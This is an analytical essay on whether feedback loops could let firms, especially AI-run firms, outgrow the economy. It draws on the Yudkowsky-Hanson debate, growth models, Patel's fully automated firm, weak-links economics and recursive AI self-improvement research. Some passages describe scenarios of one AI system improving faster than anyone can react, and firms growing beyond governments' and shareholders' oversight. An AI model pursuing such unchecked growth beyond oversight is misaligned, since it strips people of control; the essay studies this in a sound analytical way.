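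A reader objected to the claim that no company had come close, because the East India Company "gave it a damn good shake". The objection is fair, since the company did come to rule much of India, but it did so through armed force and a trade monopoly. Its history is therefore little evidence about research that funds more research. The same reader added that societies have learned from painful experience to build institutions for breaking up companies that become threatening.

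Another reader thought Newman had ignored the usual explanations of why firms stop growing, which include antitrust law, established companies passing up some new kinds of business, and markets often working better than managers. Uber, for example, would be much larger if it employed its drivers and owned their cars, but it prefers not to. Newman replied by asking whether one company could plausibly take over the whole economy if governments dropped antitrust law and changed a few other things. He thought the deeper limit was that a company's strengths in one business do not carry over to others. The technology and culture that made Google successful in web search might not serve it well in social networks.

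Google opened its social network Google+ in 2011 and closed it to consumers in 2019, while Facebook kept growing. But Google's skill at running very large numbers of computers carried over to renting them out, and its cloud business now supplies most of its growth. A company's strengths evidently carry over to some neighboring fields but not others. That is an obstacle to outgrowing the economy, which consists mostly of fields the company has never worked in.

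### The argument in premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Organizations improve their own capacity to improve.
2. The platforms had better conditions for this than any organizations before them.
3. None of them exploded.
4. So feedback of this kind tends to fade before an organization outgrows the economy around it.

The first premise is true, but it covers feedback of very different strengths. Yudkowsky used the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Programmers can apply a compiler to its own code and perhaps make it 50 percent faster, but only once, because the faster compiler is no better at finding improvements. Many of the gains companies make from reorganizing or buying new software are probably like this. Google's MapReduce was closer to a real loop, because engineers used it to build other things, possibly including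 better tools. Without measurements of how much such tools sped up work on the next ones, the premise supports only a conclusion about weak loops.

The second premise is more doubtful. Low marginal costs and network effects gave the platforms the best conditions for growth, but the best conditions for self-improvement are different. Engelbart's lab had a better plan for self-improvement but almost no revenue. Chip design may also have offered better conditions for self-improvement, since better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips. Newman mentions this loop and points out that it has not caused an uncontrolled rate of improvement.

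Studying only successful companies suits this argument, because a company that had exploded would certainly be among the most successful. In other cases, such a sample usually makes success look easier than it is. The four companies are not independent trials, however. They hired from the same pool of engineers, mostly under the same laws and in the same decades, so whatever held one back may have held back all of them.

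The third premise has been true so far. It is least secure for Nvidia, whose revenue was still doubling in late 2026, although its customers' spending seems to explain that growth better than its own research does.

The main difficulty with this argument is its final step, because a platform's growth could have stayed bounded for several reasons. Its improvements may have become smaller, it may have run out of customers, rivals may have copied it, or a government may have restricted it. The record would look the same in each case, but only shrinking improvements are fading feedback in Newman's sense. The distinction may not matter for predicting whether a firm will outgrow the economy, as long as the next firm faces the same obstacles.

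History does not show that feedback always fades, either. Newman writes that no recursive process in the Earth's history has spiraled completely out of control, since the planet still exists in its current form. Hanson's three bursts (humans displacing chimpanzees, farmers displacing hunters, and industry displacing farming) were not out of control in that sense, but they changed the world beyond recognition. Newman conceded in the comments that to a person living 20,000 years ago, modern life might reasonably look like the far side of a singularity. The record therefore best supports a conclusion about single firms, whose feedback loops have so far always run out, leaked or met an obstacle.

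### How far the record should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives an estimate of how much this conclusion should count for AI-run firms. Suppose someone gives even odds that an organizational explosion is possible for such firms. If it is impossible, human-run firms would almost certainly have stayed bounded too, so the probability of the record can be set to 1. If it is possible, let the probability of the same record be q. The updated probability that an explosion is possible is then 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5), or q / (q + 1).

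A starting belief of 50 percent falls to 47 percent with q = 0.9 and to 23 percent with q = 0.3. The table also includes two other starting beliefs.

| Probability of the record if an AI explosion is possible (q) | Belief starts at 10% | Belief starts at 50% | Belief starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 47% |

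The value of q, which assumes that an AI explosion is possible, depends on how alike human-run and AI-run firms are. If they are the same in every way that matters, human-run firms could have exploded too, and a history without a single case would be surprising, with a probability of, say, 0.1. If human-run firms lack something essential that AI-run firms have, that history is expected and has a probability of 1. Someone who is 78 percent confident that the two kinds are alike would then get a q of about 0.3 (0.78 × 0.1 + 0.22 × 1), and someone who is only 11 percent confident would get about 0.9.

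Collecting more examples of bounded companies helps the skeptic less than it seems to. Suppose the list of human-run firms became so long that, if AI-run firms would grow explosively and human-run firms were like them, at least one on the list would almost certainly have done so. Someone who thought the two kinds of firm were equally likely to be alike or different would still have a q of 0.5, and their belief in an explosion, if it started at 50 percent, could not fall below 33 percent. To lower it further, the skeptic has to show that whatever stopped the platforms would also stop a firm whose workers are software.

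## The view that the platforms say little about AI-run firms

Some people think the platforms are a poor guide to AI-run firms because they could copy their products but not their workers. Google could serve another hundred million searchers by adding machines, but to get more improvements to its search engine it had to find, hire and train more people. In their view, improving the product stayed slow and expensive, as it is in any company, whereas an AI-run firm could also copy the workers who do it. How much this would speed up growth depends on how soon the copies duplicate each other's work and run short of easy ideas.

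### What a corporation has and lacks

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind or group of minds could far exceed human ability. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Collective superintelligence is a large group of ordinary minds that together far outperform any group that exists now. Quality superintelligence works at about human speed but thinks much better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees.

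Of these categories, corporations come closest to the collective kind, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because managers can split such work into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity, which Einstein developed alone.

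Adding people can even make the result worse. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky retold a story about the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in it, and they spent over a year producing a couple of hundred lines of code and a very plain menu.

Some parts of the platforms were fast. Google's software ranks web pages in a fraction of a second, which no group of librarians could do. But people still had to decide what the software should do next, and those slower decisions held back the faster parts of the company.

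An AI-run firm might combine all three forms, which are poor substitutes for each other. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky noted that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, and that a chimpanzee, with about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, cannot do in four years what a human does in one. Corporations already have a good deal of collective intelligence, so an AI-run firm whose only advantage was a larger workforce would resemble Google more than a firm with faster or better minds would. The platforms' record would therefore be better evidence about the firm with the larger workforce.

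### Tools that stop short of the mind

Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 percent more productive than one with the equipment of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky thought the size of the gain mattered less than whether it led to further gains. A word processor that promised writers a gain of 20 percent might deliver 2 percent, because it cannot do their thinking for them, and very little of that gain would help anyone invent a better word processor.

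Yudkowsky also imagined a firm with a private 50 percent gain in productivity that leads to a further 10 percent and then a further 1 percent. Together these gains make the firm 67 percent more productive, and then the process ends. If the world outside has a thousand times as many brains, the firm will not pull ahead of it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky extends the point to all of history. Essentially the same human brain has produced every technology. People have reinvested their gains in schools, laboratories and computers, but they could not use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way those neurons work. An AI system could use its gains to make the equivalent changes to itself.

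*Sustained Strong Recursion* explains the difference with money. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. Income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If the same person puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, the investment keeps growing by 4 percent a year. Yudkowsky suggests telling the two cases apart by giving the person some extra money and checking whether future earnings rise in proportion.

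Yudkowsky applied the same test to Intel. At the time, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every eighteen months. He guessed that the doubling time would be nineteen months if Intel's engineers had to work with computers ten years older, and seventeen months if they received computers from ten years in the future. Then he supposed that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips they designed. Chips six doublings ahead would make them think 64 times faster, and progress would run 64 times faster too. If y is the time the engineers have experienced and computing speed grows as e^y, then dy/dt = e^y, and y reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's toy model.

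The Intel figures are guesses, and Yudkowsky invited anyone who worked there to correct them. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together, but neither offered a measurement. Commenters on Overcoming Bias, which hosted the debate, thought the contrast was too sharp. They argued that culture has long fed back into human thinking, and that computers do more of the design of each new generation of computers. On that account, human-run and AI-run firms differ in degree, although progress could still speed up dramatically once people are no longer involved.

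Hanson replied that a loop in which each step helps the next need not accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's model left out items found in even the simplest models of economic growth. The 64-fold speedup also requires chip buyers, factory investors and the robots that handle materials to speed up along with the engineers. Yudkowsky stated this strong assumption openly and called the scenario unrealistic. An AI-run firm that sold to human customers would only partly meet it.

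### The threshold

If a firm makes one improvement worth one unit, and every gain makes possible a further gain k times as large, the total gain is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. When k is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k), which is ten for k = 0.9, but when k is 1.1 it grows without limit. Yudkowsky takes the letter k from the physics of nuclear chain reactions.

| Gains counted | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
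|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| No end | 2 | 10 | no limit | no limit |

After two gains, a firm just below the threshold looks almost the same as one just above it. Crossing the threshold is also not enough for an organizational explosion. If k stays at 1.1 and each round takes a year, the gains grow by 10 percent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The firm would outgrow the economy quickly only if the rounds were short or k kept rising.

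A firm below the threshold can also grow for decades if it keeps receiving improvements from outside. Suppose new graduates, better chips from suppliers and published research add one unit of improvement in every round. With k = 0.9, each of those units eventually yields ten in total, so the firm settles at ten units per round. To an observer it looks like a company that improves itself, and it mostly is, but its improvement would slow to a halt without the outside units. The platforms' long growth is therefore compatible with a k below 1.

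The evidence that k is below 1 for companies is indirect. It includes the fate of Engelbart's lab and Nvidia's choice to pay out cash that it could have spent on research. No company has yet had runaway growth relative to the economy, but that would also be true if k were slightly above 1 and each round took several years. Yudkowsky gave no measured value of k for any company or AI system and described the growth curve of reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

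Yudkowsky described what would happen in each range of k. In a "fizzle", with k below 1, the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one. Near 1, AI systems gradually speed up the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Well above 1, one system improves itself faster than anyone else can react. A fizzle would most seriously undermine the view that copied workers change everything, because a firm could copy its best scientist without limit and gain almost nothing.

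Yudkowsky used chess as part of his argument that AI systems would be above 1. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Software can evidently improve a great deal without better hardware, but human programmers made these improvements, so the example does not measure feedback. Yudkowsky also observed that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that brains did not become drastically harder to improve. He called this comparison incredibly oversimplified.

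More recent measurements of software research do not settle whether returns are high enough for accelerating growth. AI developers' figures on how much of their research AI systems do don't measure these returns, since a system could do most of the work without making the next gain any larger. The case for a k above 1 still rests mainly on reasoning about how AI systems could change themselves.

### Where the gains go

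Even a strong feedback loop helps one organization only if most of the loop runs inside it. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that knowledge leaks keep competitors close together. But early humans pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees.

An AI-run firm could be in either position. If it builds its own models and keeps its methods secret, it keeps the gains. If it rents a model from an AI developer, the developer makes the improvements, and the firm's competitors can rent the improved model on the same day. In that case the feedback loop that matters runs through the developer.

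Yudkowsky thought it more likely that one system would pull ahead, mainly because he expected very large returns. But he had noticed that chess programs improved faster after their programmers began to share code, so he took seriously the possibility that many AI systems would trade improvements. Each firm would then get most of its progress from outside, as Engelbart's lab did.

### Patel's fully automated firm

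The most detailed description of a firm that could take full advantage of copying is Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*. Its subject is a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems able to do almost anything a person can. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the AI podcast, developed the description with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2023. Patel is only 25 percent confident that it is roughly right. *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the essay "important throughout".

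Patel first argues that Google cannot hire a million engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most admired programmers, but could run a million copies of an AI system with the same skill and judgment. Training would also bring a higher return. If teaching an AI system everything about one kind of data center costs $1 million and the firm runs ten thousand copies, the training costs $100 per copy, while a company with human staff has to train each person separately. Firms could also copy whole teams whose members already work well together.

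Management changes even more in Patel's account. Sundar Pichai cannot oversee some 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all of those managers, review every code change and set every product's strategy. Since the copies would want the same things, the company would no longer have employees who pursue their own interests at its expense.

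A central system, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", could learn from the experience of every copy, through written summaries or direct changes to its own model, and send out new specialized copies. Human managers, by contrast, receive filtered reports, and companies lose much of what an employee knows when that employee leaves. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year, about a quarter of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, on computing for this one system, which could test thousands of strategies before choosing one.

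Finally, a fully automated firm could copy itself into a new industry, keep the versions that succeeded and copy those again. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best corporations have not cloned themselves and taken over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. Newman observes that a company's strengths in one business may not carry over to another, but a firm that could copy itself would not need one culture that suited every industry. It could start from whichever team was best in each, though it would still need to have such a team or learn from one.

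### Shared mistakes and slow customers

Copies of one mind tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses a tenth of the faults in a program, two reviewers with unrelated blind spots together miss about a hundredth, while two identical copies that look at the program in the same way still miss a tenth. Copying also does little to improve estimates when errors are correlated. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of one half, averaging a million copies halves the variance of the error, the same reduction as averaging two independent judges.

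This weakens Patel's appeal to population size. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that societies become more inventive when ideas move easily among many people. But a million copies of one engineer vary much less than a million different engineers. Selection among copied firms also requires the firms to differ. A firm could add variety by running several different models or giving its copies different experiences, but it would lose some of the unity that Patel counts as an advantage. It would also have one clear benefit over a human company, since a single correction could remove a shared mistake from every copy once somebody found it.

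Patel himself raises a drawback to merging what the copies learn. He imagines AI systems passing their internal states directly to each other with almost no misunderstanding, but adds that it may be better to make them communicate in something like words. Having to state an idea briefly forces the sender to work out what matters.

Faster thinking also does little to make customers act faster. Suppose a firm spends one month designing an improvement and another month watching how customers respond. If AI systems make the design a hundred times faster, the whole process shrinks from two months to just over one, and speeding up design further can't bring it below one. The firm could run many trials at once, as platforms with billions of users do, and it could simulate its customers, but it would have to compare the simulations with what real customers did. The platforms also had to wait for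 their customers.

A copied worker also needs a computer to run on. If a first-rate AI engineer cost $1 an hour to run, a million of them working around the clock would cost $8.8 billion a year, which Google could afford. At $20 an hour they would cost $175 billion, close to half of Alphabet's revenue in 2025. Patel accepts this limit and says computing power would replace rare talent as the constraint. The firm would also need customers for what the million engineers make. A reader of the essay pointed out that replacing a Google engineer removes a customer from the rest of the economy, and that Google depends on advertising bought by companies that need customers.

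### Which limits would remain

On this view, an AI-run firm would escape the limits that come from employing people. It would not have to wait for graduates, lose knowledge when staff left, or add layers of managers as it grew. New ideas would still be hard to find, but the firm could put far more researchers to work on the problem.

Patel concedes the point about computing power, and he also expects markets to keep their role. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because organizing work inside them can be cheaper than buying it on the market. If AI systems coordinate at almost no cost, firms should grow much larger, and Patel asks why one of them would not absorb the whole economy. He answers, following Gwern, that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses supply. A firm that bought almost nothing from others and faced no rivals would find it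 hard to tell whether its plans were good.

Shareholders would have a harder time than they do now, because they would know almost nothing about the company, while the copies of the AI system running it would together know everything, even if those copies might not work against each other. Governments would still matter. In one of Patel's examples, the central system works out how the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, would respond if Google bought eBay.

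Copying AI workers would also help a firm's rivals. Patel expects that General Motors could run AI engineers as good as Tesla's, but that it could not get Tesla's self-driving software, or the millions of hours of driving data behind it, without stealing them. If every firm can have excellent workers, those workers give no firm a lasting lead. An AI-run firm could then outgrow the others only by holding something they could not copy, such as data, secret methods or a large share of the world's computers.

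## The view that AI firms would grow fast and then meet new limits

A firm that could copy its workers would no longer face the labor limit that slowed the platforms, but it could still be limited by chips, power, customers or tasks that software cannot yet do. This middle position is most common among economists who study automation. They expect the next scarcest input to limit growth once labor no longer does. How much the firm grows before then depends on how easily it can substitute plentiful inputs for scarce ones.

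### How one scarce input holds back the rest

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily a firm can replace human work with machine work. If machine work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, and the firm responds by using half a percent more of it relative to human work, the elasticity is 0.5.

Let K be the amount of machine work (not the ceiling of the logistic law) and L the amount of human work. If the two carry equal weight and the elasticity is σ, output is

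Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L).

At K = L = 1, output is 1. Doubling K raises it to 1/(0.25 + 0.5), or 1.33. As K grows without limit, the term 0.5/K approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2. Even unlimited machine work can only double output, after which output can grow no faster than human work.

With an elasticity above one, output has no ceiling. If σ = 2, the formula is Y = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², and a hundredfold increase in machine work raises output about thirtyfold.

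| Machine work (K), with L = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| No limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |

An elasticity σ above one is not enough to produce an organizational explosion. When σ = 2 and K is large, output is roughly a quarter of K, so reinvestment alone gives only exponential growth.

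The elasticity also affects who earns the money. If competition sets the price of each input at what one more unit adds to output, then with σ = 0.5, machine work earns half of all income when K is 1, 9 percent when K is 10, and 1 percent when K is 100. If one firm supplied all the machine work in this economy, its revenue would fall from 0.5 to 0.02 as its output grew a hundredfold. It could keep the price up by limiting supply, but then it would have to stop growing.

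The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Agriculture and manufacturing became very productive and their share of spending fell, while services that were hard to improve took a growing share. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy grows at a steady rate, and people eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income. When AI automates research, the same effect can prevent explosive growth as long as some steps in finding new ideas still need people.

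### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since built much of the case for this position. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains that computers do the arithmetic instantly, but people still decide which arithmetic is worth doing.

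Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the gain from making a group of tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the factor is 2, as in the example above. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. Work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of the economy, and at that elasticity, infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by a little under a fifth.

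They then simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving at each task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically, the economy grows by only 2.5 percent a year in 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. In this model, machines can fully replace people within any one task, but no task can replace another, so growth explodes only once machines can do every task.

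In the slow simulation, a future in which people always keep 3 percent of the tasks looks the same for about 75 years as one in which machines eventually do everything. As with the growth laws, early data cannot distinguish the two.

The historical evidence behind the simulations is weaker than the exact percentages suggest. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of the machines' minimum lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The draft is preliminary, and its fastest scenario has changed since March. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, gives 13 percent growth in 2040 for that scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because automation would come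 sooner than Jones is willing to assume.

A shortage of one input can hold back a whole economy, but a small firm can get around it by paying more to buy that input from someone else. Google, for example, could outbid other employers for engineers, but this did not increase the number of engineers in the world. Outbidding others becomes harder as a firm grows, because its own purchases begin to drive up the price. On this view, an AI-run firm could grow very fast for years but slow down well before it outgrew the economy, because it would already be buying most of the world's supply of whatever was scarce.

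### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The same reasoning applies inside an AI developer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the stock of computers stayed fixed. Cunningham is an economist at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and his eight coauthors are also economists.

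The model by Cunningham and colleagues tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a system of the same ability. Rising efficiency has two opposing effects on further progress. Ideas usually get harder to find, as in the standard model of research, but more efficient training also produces more capable AI systems, which help find further improvements. The exponent 1 + e in the hyperbolic law combines the two effects. It is the percentage by which progress speeds up when efficiency rises by 1 percent, and progress accelerates by itself only if this exponent is above 1.

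To put numbers on the condition, they rewrite it as a product of three factors that must exceed 1:

1. The return to research. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort, meaning staff and computers for experiments, has also tripled, so they set this factor to 1.
2. The gain in research effort from a more capable AI system, which nobody has measured directly.
3. The gain in capability from higher efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests, and estimate this factor at 6.5. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

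The second factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Seven such gains nearly triple research effort, and the model requires a tripling to keep progress at the same speed after efficiency has tripled.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at models from the AI developer Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Meeting the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops cannot yet sustain an acceleration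 but have been getting stronger.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the economists themselves warn. People tend to overrate such gains, and labor is only one part of the cost of research. The true figure per point may well be below 9 percent.

Two other considerations point the opposite way. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which the gain per point was probably rising. If it had risen in a straight line from zero, it would have reached about 18 percent by the end, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which published estimates range from 1.5x to 10x a year. At 10x, with the other values unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the loop would already sustain itself. At 2.5x it rises to about 18 percent. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what AI developers would have to measure.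 METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), written in part by two people who worked on the calculation, calls it "very loose".

Indirect evidence suggests that the loops are strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than its researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.

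An acceleration could also start and then stop. If training a model requires two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and the computation they need adds up, overall efficiency is 1/(1/A₁ + 1/A₂), the bottleneck formula again. If the two start equally efficient and AI systems can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Other possible bottlenecks are computers for experiments, training data and human judgment. The two METR researchers do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

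Even a lasting acceleration in research might do little for a firm's sales. AI systems may become extremely good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the messier work that most customers pay for.

Revenue can also strengthen the loop, but the 15 percent threshold doesn't account for this. When better models bring in more money, a developer can buy more chips and data, and a single firm can do so without raising the price of either much. Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening, though they expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the research loop.

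### The industrial explosion

If AI systems could run robots, and robots could build factories, chips and more robots, the economy would produce its own scarce inputs, and these weak links would stop slowing growth. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that physical output would then double about once a year.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, bases this estimate on the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace the workers, then uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow by reinvesting its own products. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change this rate, because they make up a small part of output.

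| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| The economy reinvests as much as it can | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| It reinvests half of its output | 20 months |
| It replaces fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power | closer to 2 years than 1 |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces. More factories would be pointless without workers to staff them, but robots would remove that obstacle. Binder's estimate does not depend on new inventions, so it is not affected by ideas becoming harder to find.

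Binder's reply to the weak-links argument is that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it. With a hundred workers spread evenly over twenty tasks, automating nineteen leaves all hundred for the last one, and output can rise twentyfold before labor runs short again. Jones and Tonetti's calculation for remote work leaves out this effect because it holds the rest of production fixed, so the freed workers have nothing to do. But a displaced accountant may not be able to do the last task, especially if it remains unautomated because it takes rare skill.

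The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product, because prices would collapse as machines made more of everything. He accepts that babysitting and other human services would become relatively expensive. Output of cars, steel and houses could therefore multiply while measured growth stayed modest. A firm that made a thousand times as much steel at a thousandth of the price would have the same revenue, so it would be no closer to outgrowing the economy.

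The remaining disagreement is mostly about technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer version of the argument, says that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation supports this, since growth explodes in it once machines can do every task.

Production would double much more slowly at first than later. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because the economy has few robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce. Electricity would take about four years to double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production now doubles about every three years. It also finds that suppliers of high-precision gears could support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly thirty times present output, though it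 expects this limit to rise.

An industrial explosion does not require any one firm to pull ahead. A firm could pull ahead if it alone automated, but its suppliers and rivals would have to buy no robots while it grew. If it started at 0.1 percent of today's world output and doubled its output every year, it would take ten years to reach 100 percent.

### Where the three views part

People who expect AI-run firms to escape the old limits and people who expect them to meet new ones would predict much the same first few years, with revenue soaring at firms with few employees. They differ on what happens to prices, wages and profits afterward. Competition could impose a severe new limit. Aghion and colleagues note that if AI makes it easier for rivals to take the profits from a discovery, firms may stop paying for the human research that growth still needs.

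The table lists what each view predicts on six points.

| | The platforms' limits will return | AI-run firms escape those limits | AI firms meet new limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Time spent with AI products levels off, and revenue growth slows with it | Revenue keeps climbing after usage by people levels off, because AI systems work unattended | Revenue outgrows usage, then slows where people must check or approve the work |
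| Market size | Growth fades once AI firms have won most software and advertising budgets | AI firms win money that now goes to wages, in one industry after another | AI firms replace much paid work, but its price falls, so revenue lags far behind output |
| Labor | Headcount rises roughly in step with revenue | Revenue per employee rises with no sign of leveling off | Revenue per employee jumps, and pay rises for the tasks that still need people |
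| Physical capital | Growth slows even when chips and power are plentiful | More computing power keeps bringing faster improvement | Growth tracks the supply of chips and power, and their prices rise |
| Competition | Rivals catch up within months, and no leader keeps its gains | The leader's advantage widens with each generation of AI systems | Profits shift to the owners of whatever is scarce |
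| Government | Regulators or courts restrain a firm long before it rivals the economy | Firms grow faster than governments can respond | Permits and local opposition slow construction more than they slow software |

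## Whether user attention and demand cap growth

An ad-funded platform sells its users' attention, and people have only so much of it. Its revenue over any period is the product of four terms:

revenue = users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

The number of users cannot exceed the number of people, and nobody can use an app for more than 24 hours a day. The number of ads per hour is also limited, though less strictly, because people leave an app that shows too many. The price of an ad depends on how much it earns the advertiser. If one viewer in 500 buys something on which the advertiser makes $10, showing the ad once is worth at most 2 cents. If the platform learns to find viewers of whom one in 250 buys, the same ad is worth up to 4 cents.

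### The sum for Meta

In the third quarter of 2026 Meta took in $64.6 billion, nearly all of it from ads, and 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day. That comes to 19 cents per user per day. Meta does not publish the hours or the number of ads. If the average user spent an hour a day in the apps and saw 20 ads in that hour (both numbers are guesses), each ad would earn just under a cent:

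3.64 billion users × 92 hours × 20 ads × $0.00965 = $64.6 billion

Meta publishes the growth in its users, ads shown and average price per ad. Dividing the growth in ads by the growth in users gives the growth in ads per user, which reflects changes in both the hours each user spends and the ads shown per hour. The table shows growth over the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Daily users | Growth in users | Growth in ads per user | Growth in price per ad | Growth in revenue |
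|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 3.54 billion | 8% | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| Q4 2025 | 3.58 billion | 7% | 10% | 6% | 24% |
| Q1 2026 | 3.56 billion | 4% | 14% | 12% | 33% |
| Q2 2026 | 3.60 billion | 3% | 11% | 12% | 28% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.64 billion | 3% | 7% | 14% | 26% |

User growth fell from the 8 percent that Meta (2025) reported to 3 percent within a year. The number of users slipped in early 2026, which Meta (2026) attributed to internet disruptions in Iran and a Russian restriction on WhatsApp. Ads per user grew fastest in that quarter, and their growth has slowed since. The price per ad now contributes the most to revenue growth.

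### Signs of saturation

In February 2022 Meta reported the first fall in Facebook's daily users, from 1.930 billion to 1.929 billion, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value the next day. The number of daily users then grew again, reaching 2.11 billion by the end of 2023, when Meta stopped publishing it separately. Meta's revenue fell by 1 percent in 2022 because the average price of an ad fell by 16 percent, even though Meta showed 18 percent more ads than in 2021.

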